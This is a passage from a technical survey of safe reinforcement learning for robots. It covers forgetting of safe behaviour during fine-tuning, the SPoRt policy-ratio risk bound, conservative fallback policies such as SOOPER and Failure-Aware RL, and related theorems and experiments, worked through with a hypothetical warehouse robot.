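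*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the amount a model forgets depends on the KL divergence between its new and old policies, measured on the new task. An operator could track a clone's divergence from its starting policy as an early warning. The paper also found that reinforcement learning on a policy's own fresh experience causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. That advantage may not extend to Marvel, because SAC reuses old experience. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), models lost abilities on reasoning problems even though the set of problems never changed. Replaying successful attempts reduced the forgetting and often sped up learning.

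These studies measure skill, but safe behaviour can fade too. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots that lost legs and later got them back, under a speed limit that never changed. Violations still rose after every change, for all the methods tested.

They tested two remedies based on elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. One also subtracted five times the cost from the reward. On the running robot it averaged a total cost of 393 per task, compared with 496 for CPO. The other gave extra protection to parameters linked to low-cost behaviour but didn't penalise cost, and it averaged 6,294, not much better than the 7,368 of ordinary PPO. Remembering safe behaviour therefore doesn't remove the need for a constraint.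 On a set of robot-arm tasks, however, the remedy with the cost penalty succeeded only 14% of the time, while CPO succeeded 85% of the time but incurred almost three times the cost.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured the loss of safety more directly. In Frozen Lake, a small grid world, an agent must cross a lake without falling into holes. They trained a safe policy on one layout, fine-tuned it with PPO on another and tested it again on the first. The fine-tuned policy still chose a safe action in 88% of the states next to danger, but only 10% of its attempts to cross were safe. Unsafe actions in a few states can make nearly every attempt unsafe if those states lie on the agent's usual route. Elastic weight consolidation raised the two figures to 94% and 60%, and a proven limit on how far each parameter could move kept both at 100%.

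In a second grid world, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, the fine-tuned policy also became unsafe in about 7% of such states. All its attempts were still safe because its route happened to miss those states. Expected cost would not reflect this loss until something, such as a blocked aisle, sent the agent back into the forgotten states. An operator could check the warehouse robot for this problem by starting it in simulation from states in the old controller's records and counting unsafe steps.

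## How far a policy can depart from a safe one before the guarantee fails

A policy can lose safe behaviour during fine-tuning without any sign in ordinary operation, so an operator may want to bound the risk before running the new policy. *SPoRt* (Safe Policy Ratio), by Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, provides such a bound. The operator first tests a safe base policy, and the result bounds the risk of any new policy that stays close enough to it. The method doesn't need a model of the environment or a list of dangerous actions.

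The bound applies to the probability that an episode violates a safety requirement, not to average cost. For the warehouse robot, the requirement could be that an episode contains at most 25 unsafe steps.

### Testing the base policy

If the base policy violates the requirement with probability $\epsilon$, the chance that $N$ independent episodes are all safe is $(1-\epsilon)^N$. For $\epsilon=0.0016$ and $N=10{,}000$, this is about one in 10 million. An operator who sees 10,000 safe episodes in a row can therefore be almost certain that the violation probability is no higher than 0.0016.

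If $k$ of the episodes violate the requirement, the bound is the value of $\epsilon$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}=10^{-7}.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ violations or fewer. Cloete and colleagues ran about 10,000 episodes of their base policy and obtained a bound of 0.009, which corresponds to about 45 violations. The policy's actual violation rate is therefore probably closer to 0.0045, and the bound is higher because it has to hold with near certainty.

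Smaller bounds need much more testing. Cloete's conference talk on *SPoRt* uses a base bound of 0.00017 as an example. Establishing that bound at the same confidence would take about 95,000 episodes without a violation. This is feasible in a simulator, but few operators could do it with a real robot.

### The bound for a new policy

The new policy must satisfy one condition. In every state $s$, it may make no action $a$ more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the base policy does:

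$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)}\le\alpha.$$

To see what this implies, consider a complete episode with $T$ actions. Its probability under a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $p$ gives the probability of each next state. Dividing the episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy cancels $\mu$ and $p$, which are the same for both. Only the product of $T$ action ratios remains, and each ratio is at most $\alpha$. No episode is therefore more than $\alpha^T$ times as likely under the new policy. Adding up the probabilities of all the unsafe episodes gives

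$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{violation})\le\alpha^T\,P_{\text{base}}(\text{violation})\le\alpha^T\epsilon_{\text{base}}.$$

Cloete and colleagues reach the same result by working forward through sets of states, one step at a time. The cancellation explains why the method needs no model of the environment, but it also means that the guarantee holds only while the environment stays as it was during testing. They extend the theorem to changed environments, provided that the new probability of every outcome stays within a known multiple of the old one. A new shelf in the warehouse could violate this condition by making previously impossible collisions possible, because any finite multiple of zero is still zero.

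With $\epsilon_{\text{base}}=0.009$ and $T=21$, the values in the paper's experiment, $\alpha=1.12$ gives a bound of $0.009\times 10.8\approx 0.1$. At $\alpha=1.25$ the bound is 0.98, which guarantees almost nothing. In longer episodes, the policy can depart less from the safe one before the guarantee fails. Over the warehouse robot's 1,000 steps, the bound reaches ten times its base value at $\alpha\approx 1.0023$.

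### Whether the true risk can reach the bound

Cloete and colleagues explain that the bound is loose because it multiplies the probability of every action by $\alpha$ at every step, even though a policy that makes some actions more likely has to make others less likely. At $\alpha=1.25$ and $T=21$, the probabilities of all possible episodes would add up to 108 instead of 1.

Some tasks reach the bound exactly, although the paper's appendix states that it is exact only when $\alpha=1$. Suppose a robot fails only if it drifts left on all 21 steps of an episode, and the base policy drifts left 79.9% of the time. The base policy fails in $0.799^{21}\approx 0.9\%$ of episodes. A new policy that drifts left 1.12 times as often, or 89.5% of the time, fails in 9.7%, which equals the bound. A similar task exists for any base risk, ratio and episode length for which the bound is below 1, so no better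 bound can follow from those three numbers alone.

Many real dangers don't work like this. Suppose a single excessive speed at a doorway counts as a violation, and the robot's other actions don't affect how often it meets a doorway. Making that speed 1.12 times as likely then raises the risk by a factor of at most 1.12, so the bound is far too pessimistic. An operator who knows which kind of failure to expect could judge how seriously to take the bound, but SPoRt is meant for operators who don't know.

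### Projection and Projected PPO

An ordinary learned policy won't keep to the ratio by itself. *SPoRt* therefore projects it at every time step, replacing its action distribution with the closest one that satisfies the condition, as measured by KL divergence. The method assumes that both policies draw each action from a normal distribution. For a single action, such as speed, the largest ratio between the projected policy and the base policy is

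$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{proj}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{(m_{\text{proj}}-m_{\text{base}})^2}{2\,(\sigma_{\text{base}}^2-\sigma_{\text{proj}}^2)}\right),$$

where $m$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. With several actions, the method multiplies their ratios together, so they all share the same $\alpha$.

The formula requires $\sigma_{\text{proj}}<\sigma_{\text{base}}$, so the projected policy must explore less than the base policy. If its distribution were wider, the ratio of its probability density to the base policy's would grow without limit for extreme actions. Even with equal widths, the ratio is unlimited if the means differ, because it keeps growing along one tail.

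The formula also determines how far the mean can move. The table shows the results for the warehouse robot at the doorway, where the base policy's speed has a mean of 0.6 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.1. The bounds assume $\epsilon_{\text{base}}=0.009$.

| $\alpha$ | Bound for 21 steps | Bound for 1,000 steps | Largest change in mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0023 | 0.0094 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |
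| 1.12 | 0.097 | none | 0.011 |
| 1.25 | 0.98 | none | 0.021 |
| 5 | none | none | 0.12 |
| 100 | none | none | 0.25 |

With episodes of 1,000 steps, the robot could speed up by about a fifth of a millimetre per second before the guaranteed upper bound on its risk rose tenfold. At $\alpha=100$, it could pass the doorway at a mean speed of 0.85, just below the danger threshold of 0.9, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

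These limits are restrictive for a policy cloned from a cautious controller. The permitted change is proportional to the base policy's standard deviation, so a clone with a standard deviation of 0.01 could move only a tenth as far as one with a standard deviation of 0.1. A deterministic controller allows no change, because any new action is infinitely more likely than before. The operator could add noise to the controller, but that adds risk, and the test episodes would have to include the noise.

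Projected PPO trains a policy under this restriction. The network starts as a copy of the base policy and stays frozen while its critic learns to evaluate it. During training, the agent acts only through the projected policy. Ordinary PPO limits how far each update moves the network from its previous version, whereas Projected PPO limits how far the network moves from the projected policy that collected the data, which keeps it from drifting far outside the permitted region. This region never widens, unlike the one in SPACE. The base policy has to keep running after training because the projection needs its output at every step, but the calculation takes only milliseconds.

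### The reach-avoid experiment

Cloete and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium with a simulated point robot that must reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding a circular hazard. Hitting the hazard or running out of time counts as a violation. The new policies were rewarded for reaching the goal, with the aim of getting there faster.

The researchers made two changes to keep episodes short. They let the robot choose an action only a tenth as often, and they cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21 once the trained base policy needed only about 14. Choosing actions less often also reduces safety, because the robot corrects its mistakes less often. For the warehouse robot, this change would reduce 1,000 decisions to 100, and the ratio at which the bound grows tenfold would rise from 1.0023 to 1.023. The shorter time limit turns some slow successes into violations, so the researchers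 chose the limit that allowed the largest $\alpha$ after accounting for this.

They compared two kinds of new policy. The first had learned to drive straight at the goal, ignoring the hazard, and they applied the projection only at test time. They trained the second with Projected PPO, separately for each value of $\alpha$. They then ran each setting for 1,000 test episodes and used the results to compute the test bounds in the table, with the same method that certified the base policy.

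| $\alpha$ | Guarantee | Projected PPO: test bound | Projected PPO: steps to goal | Hazard ignored in training: test bound | Hazard ignored in training: steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | about 0.025 | 14.0 | about 0.025 | 14.0 |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | about 0.025 | 13.7 | about 0.025 | 13.7 |
| 100 | none | about 0.025 | 12.0 | far higher | 11.3 |

The step counts are averages over successful episodes. At $\alpha=1.12$, where the guarantee is still meaningful, both policies were 2.1% faster than the base policy. At $\alpha=100$, the Projected PPO policy was 14.3% faster and its test bound had not changed. The other policy was 19.3% faster, but its average path ran through the hazard. Most of the speed gain therefore came at ratios where the method provides no guarantee.

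Cloete and colleagues argue that Projected PPO did better because its policy learned with the projection in place. It turned more tightly around the hazard with less random variation, while the hazard-blind policy's average path moved into danger. This is plausible, but the two policies also used different learning algorithms. Hitting the hazard didn't end the episode while the hazard-blind policy was learning, but it apparently did for the Projected PPO policy, which gave that policy a reason to avoid the hazard regardless of the projection.

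The researchers counted violations only in finished policies. Projected PPO trained for 30,000 steps, or roughly 2,100 episodes. Over that period, a guarantee of 0.1 would permit about 210 violations, while the base policy would probably produce about 10. Training the base policy with SAC also caused several violations, and the researchers suggest doing this training in a simulator or with a safety harness.

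### The gap between the guarantee and the tests

Even at $\alpha=100$, the Projected PPO policy was about as safe as the base policy, as far as 1,000 episodes can show. Its test bound of 0.025 is higher than the base policy's 0.009 mostly because there were fewer test episodes. If the confidence level was the same, 1,000 episodes without any violation would still give a bound of 0.016, and 0.025 corresponds to three or four violations. The base policy would be expected to have four or five in as many episodes.

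Suppose an operator accepts violations in at most 10% of episodes, and each violating episode has a cost of 1. The base policy then has a safety margin of at least 0.091. At $\alpha=1.12$ the guaranteed margin is only 0.003, but the actual margin, based on the tests, is at least 0.075. An operator who relied on the guarantee alone would stop there and give up most of the possible improvement.

Only part of the gap is mathematical slack, because the guarantee covers every policy within the ratio, including any that heads for the hazard, whereas each test covers one policy. At $\alpha=100$, one policy was about as safe as the base and another drove into the hazard, so an operator could not have predicted from the ratio alone which to expect. The test bounds also required the robot to run 1,000 episodes with the new policy, which is the exposure that a guarantee in advance is supposed to avoid.

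In the talk on *SPoRt*, Cloete suggests treating $\alpha$ as a setting for risk aversion until better bounds are available. That would allow more useful ratios such as 5 or 10. But it gives up the guarantee, and the operator would have to find a safe value by trial and error, as with the imitation weight in the recipe.

### Tighter bounds since SPoRt

A tighter bound has to use more information than the base risk, the ratio and the episode length. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses the base policy's recorded actions. Its method caps the new policy's probability of each action at $\alpha$ times the base policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The method starts with a very small $\alpha$ and raises it, estimating the new policy's risk at each value. The estimate gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more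 often, and it includes one imaginary observation with the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome. The method stops raising $\alpha$ when the estimate exceeds the operator's tolerance.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 actions, of which 5 led to violations, and the weights add up to about 1,000. If a capped policy makes those 5 actions three times as likely, and raises no other action's probability by a larger factor, the estimated risk is $(5\times3+3)/1{,}003\approx 1.8\%$. If it makes them half as likely and some harmless actions three times as likely, the estimate is about 0.5%. SPoRt's bound would be the same for both policies because they have the same largest ratio.

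Prinster and colleagues prove that if the tolerance is $\tau$ and the largest possible loss is $B$, the expected loss is at most

$$\tau+\max(\tau,\,B-\tau)\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one recorded observation were replaced. With $\tau=0.05$, $B=1$ and $\kappa=0.02$, the bound is 0.069. It holds on average over situations and over possible sets of records, so an unlucky set of records could still lead to a cap that is too high. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

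In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic test problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept this rate under control. With tolerances above 0.6, which are far looser than anyone would accept for collisions, the search found slightly better sequences than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

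Each round of the method also involves only one action. For a whole robot episode, the weight would be the product of all the action ratios, so the weights would grow exponentially, as in SPoRt. At 1,000 steps, a few recorded episodes could dominate the estimate.

Another approach adds a term to the base policy's risk instead of multiplying it. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. If this is at most $\delta$ in every state, the two policies' distributions over states and actions differ by at most $(t+1)\delta$ at step $t$. The same argument bounds the violation probability of an episode of $T$ steps by $\epsilon_{\text{base}}+T\delta$, which grows linearly with $T$. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.1 over 21 steps, $\delta$ could be at most 0.0043, which would let the warehouse robot's mean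 speed change by about 0.001 metres per second. SPoRt's bound allows ten times as much change because it uses the base policy's low risk. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives tighter bounds for long tasks than the classical ones, which grow with the square of the task length, but its bounds concern expected return, not violations.

Average measures of distance are easier to enforce than a maximum ratio, but they protect poorly against rare events. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between two distributions can be as small as desired while their rare, extreme outcomes differ by any chosen amount. At the doorway, the base policy picks a dangerous speed on 0.135% of steps. Another policy could do so ten times as often with a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.019. The chi-squared divergence is somewhat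 stricter because it penalises increases in rare actions more heavily. By a bound in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), the same limit on chi-squared divergence would let dangerous speeds become at most about five times as likely. Imitation terms and trust regions based on KL divergence therefore can't replace SPoRt's condition.

Some methods renew the certificate after every update, so it only has to cover the latest change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) measures a safe distance under the current policy and then enlarges it in proportion to the size of the next policy change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar correction to controllers that change from episode to episode. Both assume a limit on how strongly a policy change affects the outcome, and this limit is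 hard to know in an unfamiliar environment.

An operator could also renew SPoRt's certificate by testing the new policy and making it the next base policy. Each round would take about 10,000 more episodes and narrow the policy, which leaves less room for the next round. At $\alpha=1.12$, the policy would narrow by about 5% per round if the mean moved as far as possible.

Anisimov and colleagues point out that SPoRt's bound becomes useless over long episodes. They instead prove limits on how far each network parameter can move that keep the policy's preferred action safe in every state next to danger. Because risk doesn't accumulate from step to step, the guarantee holds for episodes of any length. But the policy must always take its preferred action, and the designer has to label the unsafe actions in advance, which is easy only in small environments like the paper's grid worlds.

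## Keeping the conservative policy as a fallback

A policy that must stay close to a safe one has little room to improve in long episodes. Another approach is to let the learner depart freely from the conservative policy, which takes over before the learner exceeds the cost limit. This is the reverse of methods that add a learned correction to a frozen controller, where the network can override the controller.

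### Handing over after the first unsafe step

An early version is the guide method, in which an untrained learner imitates a policy that already avoids danger. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained their guide without information about the later task and rewarded it only for moving around, as described in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*.

They compared two ways of sharing control. In one, the learner starts each episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step and keeps control until the episode ends. In the other, the guide's share of control falls linearly over training. On three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs of each, the takeover method kept cost within the limit throughout training, but the linear schedule exceeded the limit on the two harder tasks.

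Yang and colleagues also pretrained policies to move around safely, then fine-tuned them on the real task with CPO or with SAC and a Lagrange multiplier. These policies had no guide that could take over. Starting out safe didn't make training any safer and may have done harm, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of adapting to a new reward. An untrained learner with a fallback was therefore safer than a pretrained learner without one.

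Waiting for the first unsafe step before switching to the guide is risky, because that step may be the accident. It can also waste the allowance of unsafe steps. If the warehouse robot brushes a shelf on step 10, the guide controls it for the remaining 990 steps, leaving 24 of the 25 permitted unsafe steps unused.

### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which Wendl, As and colleagues present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses a forecast to decide when to hand over. At step $t$ the learner proposes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the algorithm computes

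$$\Phi_t=\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau}c_\tau+\gamma^{t}\,Q_C(s_t,a_t),$$

where the sum is the discounted cost so far and $Q_C$ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and the conservative policy chooses every action after that. If $\Phi_t$ is below the limit $d$, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the conservative policy acts.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the cost so far is 10. If the discounted forecast for the proposed action is 12, the total is 22 and the learner acts. A forecast of 16 would bring the total to 26, over the limit, so the conservative policy would take over. The algorithm repeats this test at every step, so the learner can regain control later in the episode.

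The learner may enter states that the conservative policy would avoid, as long as the conservative policy could still finish the episode from there within the limit. This rule enforces the limit but doesn't preserve the conservative policy's safety margin, so the learner may use up all 20 points of the warehouse controller's margin. An operator who wants to keep a margin of 10 has to set $d$ to 15.

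Discounting also requires care in long episodes. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the steps after step 200 can add at most 13.4 to the total, even if all of them are unsafe. If the cost by then is below 11.6, a forecast without added pessimism can no longer trigger a handover at a limit of 25. A robot that takes 25 unsafe steps, spread evenly over 1,000, has a discounted cost of about 2.5, so 2.5 would be a more sensible limit for the discounted total.

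### How uncertainty enters the forecast

SOOPER forecasts cost by learning a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. The model is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that each predict the next state. Their predictions differ more where the robot has less experience, and the spread $\sigma$ measures the model's uncertainty.

Ideally, the forecast would be the conservative policy's cost under the worst model that still fits the data. Finding that model is intractable, so SOOPER runs the average model and adds a charge for uncertainty:

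$$Q_C(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c_t+w\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

With a large enough weight $w$, this is an upper bound on the worst case.

The fallback takes over less often as the robot gathers data, because the uncertainty charge shrinks. Suppose the forecast of 16 consists of 11 for predicted cost and 5 for uncertainty. After more driving in similar places, the uncertainty charge falls to 2, which lowers the forecast to 13 and the total to 23. The learner may then take an action that the rule previously blocked. The robot now has better evidence that the action is safe enough, though the action is no safer than before.

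This works only if the robot can learn about the blocked action without taking it. SOOPER relies on generalisation from nearby states and actions, and it gives the learner a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. The uncertainty penalty counteracts this bonus, so the learner tends to explore near the edge of what the rule permits. In a test on CartpoleSwingup, where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright, the learner failed to expand the safe region when the bonus was too small and sacrificed reward for exploration when it was too large.

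### Simulated training that ends at the handover

The learner trains mostly on simulated episodes inside the learned model, where unsafe actions do no damage. A simulated episode ends when the switching rule would hand control to the conservative policy on the real robot. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the conservative policy would earn from there.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward of 30 in a fast aisle before the handover, and the conservative policy would earn another 40, for a total of 70. A second aisle earns 80 without any handover, so the learner chooses it. If the model's uncertainty later falls enough to let the robot drive the whole fast aisle, which earns 100, the learner switches.

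The learner thus has a reason to avoid handovers, but only when doing so increases its reward. The simulated problem has no separate constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier, which is one of the main difficulties of fine-tuning a pretrained safe policy directly.

Wendl and colleagues tested a version whose simulated episodes continued past the handover. On CartpoleSwingup and a simulated race car, this version kept incurring high costs because its training did not reflect that its actions would trigger the fallback. When simulated episodes ended at the handover, the number of handovers fell over training.

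In another experiment, the learner trained on costs in the model with CRPO, a standard constrained algorithm, while the switching rule stayed in place on the real system. This was also safe, but the learner improved more slowly and earned less reward. So the switching rule provides the safety, and ending episodes early teaches the learner to rely on it less.

### The safety and regret theorems

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost is at most $d$ in every episode of training. It covers the combined system of learner and fallback, and it needs four main assumptions:

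- Random disturbances to the system follow a normal distribution, though the researchers note that a somewhat broader class would also work.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known bounds on how fast.
- The dynamics are regular enough to learn from limited data, and the true dynamics always lie within the model's uncertainty band.
- The conservative policy meets the limit under every model that is plausible before training starts. Its expected cost from any state is also no higher than that of the best policy that meets the constraint.

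SOOPER's safety depends most on the last assumption, because the method can only preserve the safety of a policy that is already safe. A clone of the warehouse controller with an expected cost of 31 would break the limit whenever the learner handed control to it at the start of an episode.

A clone is a questionable fallback even if its own expected cost is low. The learner hands over in states it reached by driving differently from the controller, and copying errors are usually worst in unfamiliar states. The forecast should catch some of these errors, since it covers what the fallback would do from each state, but only if the model is right about those states. If the original controller can keep running, it makes more sense to start the learner from the clone and use the controller as the fallback. But the theorem assumes that the fallback draws its actions from a normal distribution, so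 a deterministic controller would need a little added noise.

The proof also requires a very large weight on uncertainty. With $\gamma=0.99$, costs of at most 1, four state variables, disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an uncertainty band two standard deviations wide on each side, $w$ comes to about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add nearly 600 to the forecast, and the learner would never get to act. In the experiments, $w$ is instead an adjustable setting. On CartpoleSwingup, raising it made the agent meet the constraint more reliably but reduced the reward. The experiments also used neural networks, whose uncertainty estimates may be wrong, so the theorem explains the design but does not prove that the tested systems are safe.

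The regret theorem concerns reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that meets the constraint and $\bar\pi_n$ the combination of learner and fallback in episode $n$. Over $N$ episodes, the total shortfall is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_R(\pi^*)-J_R(\bar\pi_n)\big)\le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from the data. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on the average shortfall. But $\Gamma$ usually grows with the amount of data, and if it grows as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound on the average no longer shrinks. The theorem also assumes that the best policy's cost is strictly below the limit, though it may be arbitrarily close.

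The proof splits the shortfall into the learner's failure to find the best policy in the simulated problem and the loss from unnecessary handovers, which would interrupt even the best policy while the forecast was too pessimistic. Both shrink as the model improves. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the policy at the end of training and allowed arbitrarily poor performance during training.

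### Rivals that started from the same policy

The experiments are useful for judging the fallback because all the methods in the main comparisons started from the same conservative policy for each task, so differences in the starting policy can't explain the results. Two competing methods, CRPO and a primal-dual method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, had no fallback. The third, SAILR, has a backup policy but uses a different rule for handing over control.

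Five simulated tasks tested transfer from one set of physics to another. A point robot had to reach goals among obstacles, a race car had to reach a target, a cart had to swing up a pole, and two walking robots had to keep their joints within set limits. The researchers trained the conservative policies with altered physics, such as different motor strengths, friction or pole lengths. For the race car, the training simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground. They made the policies cautious by adding a penalty wherever randomised versions of the simulator disagreed.

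The safety measure was the cost limit minus the highest average cost at any point in training. By this measure, SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, with five runs of each, while the competing methods sometimes exceeded it. When a competing method did meet the constraint, SOOPER's reward was about as high or higher.

In another test, the agent controlled the cart and pole from three small greyscale images instead of exact measurements. The project page for *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reports that only SOOPER met the constraint throughout learning. SAILR violated it despite having a backup policy, so a fallback isn't enough if the agent switches to it at the wrong time.

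The researchers also started from 2 million transitions recorded in a Safety Gym navigation task. They trained a conservative policy on this data alone, using a learned model and a penalty for uncertainty. The policy met the constraint and performed reasonably well. When training continued in the simulator, SOOPER stayed safe and outperformed all three rival methods.

Each cost figure is an average over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit. The figures also measure the learner and fallback together, so they don't show how the finished learner would behave alone. An operator who removed the fallback would lose the safety guarantee.

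In one robustness test, random disturbances of up to an eighth of the full action range in either direction caused no violations on any of the five transfer tasks, even though the conservative policies had trained without disturbances. In the other test, SOOPER started from three policies with different levels of caution and reached about the same performance from each. A more cautious fallback therefore earns somewhat less reward early on but need not limit the final policy.

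### Separating the warm start from the fallback

In most of these experiments, the conservative policy was both the learner's starting point and its fallback. Wendl and colleagues separated these roles on a navigation task by halving the radius of the goal the conservative policy had trained on, which made the goal harder to find. The alternative fallback was a hand-written routine that braked the robot.

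| Learner's starting policy | Fallback | Result within 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy | Conservative policy | Safe, and learned fastest |
| Conservative policy | Braking | Safe, but learned more slowly |
| Untrained | Conservative policy | Did not converge |
| Untrained | Braking | Did not converge |

The learner needed the warm start to solve the task in time. The braking routine kept the robot within the limit, but a stopped robot makes no progress and collects little useful experience. The conservative policy keeps the robot moving toward the goal after it takes over. The braking versions also used SAILR's handover rule, so the choice of fallback may explain only part of the difference in speed.

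Together with the pretrained policies of Yang and colleagues, this suggests that starting from the conservative policy mainly saves time, while keeping it available prevents violations. A designer who clones a controller and then switches it off would get only the time savings.

### A race car on real hardware

The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three obstacles made of tyres. Delays in the motors and tracking system made the car hard to predict. The conservative policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and the learner then trained on the real car.

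Averaged over five runs, the finished system earned about twice the reward of the conservative policy and met the constraint throughout training. CRPO, the only competing method in this test, did not always meet the constraint. Because the plots show only averages, they could hide a brief violation in one of the runs.

The car may have touched tyres and still met the constraint. The cost of a collision is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at twice the speed incurs four times the cost. This is sensible for a toy car among tyres, but for a robot near people the designer would probably want to penalize any contact.

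In a second version, the conservative policy came from 25,000 recorded transitions on the real car, or roughly ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on it without breaking the constraint. The simulator-trained policy had collected the data, so this version still depended on already having a safe way to drive the car.

### Failure-Aware RL for robot arms

SOOPER's conservative policy can do the whole task, but in robot manipulation the fallback is often a policy that only gets the robot out of unsafe situations. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) train such a recovery policy to prevent failures that require a person to step in, such as breaking an object or pushing it out of reach.

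Their method is closer to the clone-then-improve recipe than SOOPER is. The task policy and the recovery policy both start as clones of demonstrations, which for the recovery policy show the robot backing away from near-failures. Both then improve by training on recorded data. A third set of demonstrations, in which the robot fails, helps train a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. Only the task policy keeps learning on the robot.

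At each step, the model imagines the task policy continuing for $H$ steps and adds up the discounted probabilities of failure:

$$C_H=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\;\mathbb{P}(\text{failure at step } i).$$

If $C_H$ exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. This forecast assumes that the learner keeps acting, whereas SOOPER's assumes that the fallback takes over after one action. Failure-Aware RL can therefore intervene when the learner is heading toward failure, even if there is still plenty of time to avoid it. But it doesn't check whether the recovery policy can return the robot to safety, and it doesn't track past cost.

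On a real robot arm, the method reduced failures by 73.1% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, measured across 50 training episodes on each of three tasks. The tasks were pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle and kicking a ball on uneven turf. Collecting all the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task. This included deliberately steering the robot into failures, which the 73.1% figure doesn't count. Deliberate failures are acceptable with a cheap stand-in for a fragile object, but less so when a warehouse robot could injure a worker.

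Li and colleagues also report an average performance gain of 11.3%, measured from the method's own starting performance. By the same calculation, ordinary fine-tuning gained 15%, though from lower starting scores, and it finished ahead on one of the three tasks. The results support a large reduction in failures with little or no loss of performance, but not faster improvement.

Their theorem states that replacing risky actions with recovery actions makes learning faster as well as safer. It assumes that safe actions are, on average, better for the task than risky ones. This assumption is reasonable when a failure ruins the attempt, but it would not hold for a warehouse robot that saves time by speeding past a doorway where it only occasionally meets someone.

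In simulation, the method reduced failures by an average of 43.6% on four tasks. The table shows the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of fine-tuning, along with the results of replacing each of the method's two main parts.

| Task | Full method | Simpler failure predictor | Planner instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
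| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The simpler predictor estimates the risk directly, without predicting the next few steps. Both replacements did worst with the rolling ball, where a small mistake quickly becomes impossible to correct. Even the full method, which makes failures rarer but doesn't enforce any limit on them, failed in hundreds or thousands of episodes.

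Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policy with CPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and P3O, which adds a penalty for breaking the constraint. None of these had a recovery policy. On each task, Failure-Aware RL earned between 2 and 12 times as much reward as the best of them. Because all the methods started from the same policy, the comparison shows how much constrained algorithms can damage a pretrained policy's performance. It covers only reward, so it doesn't show which method failed least often.

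### Staying safe without a fallback

A fallback may not be necessary if the learner is pessimistic enough when it chooses its policy. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of SOOPER's creators, argue that penalizing uncertainty can make a method too conservative. They instead sample several plausible models of the environment and accept a policy only if it meets the cost limit in every one.

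Suppose five models predict costs of 14, 16, 17, 19 and 23 for a new route for the warehouse robot. All five are below the limit of 25, so the sampling method lets the robot try the route. A method that added an uncertainty penalty of 10 to the average of 17.8 would reject it, because the total of 27.8 is over the limit. The sampling method would also reject the route if one model predicted 27.

This method requires each policy to visit enough uncertain states instead of giving a bonus for exploration. The requirement has no effect if the policy with the most reward already meets it.

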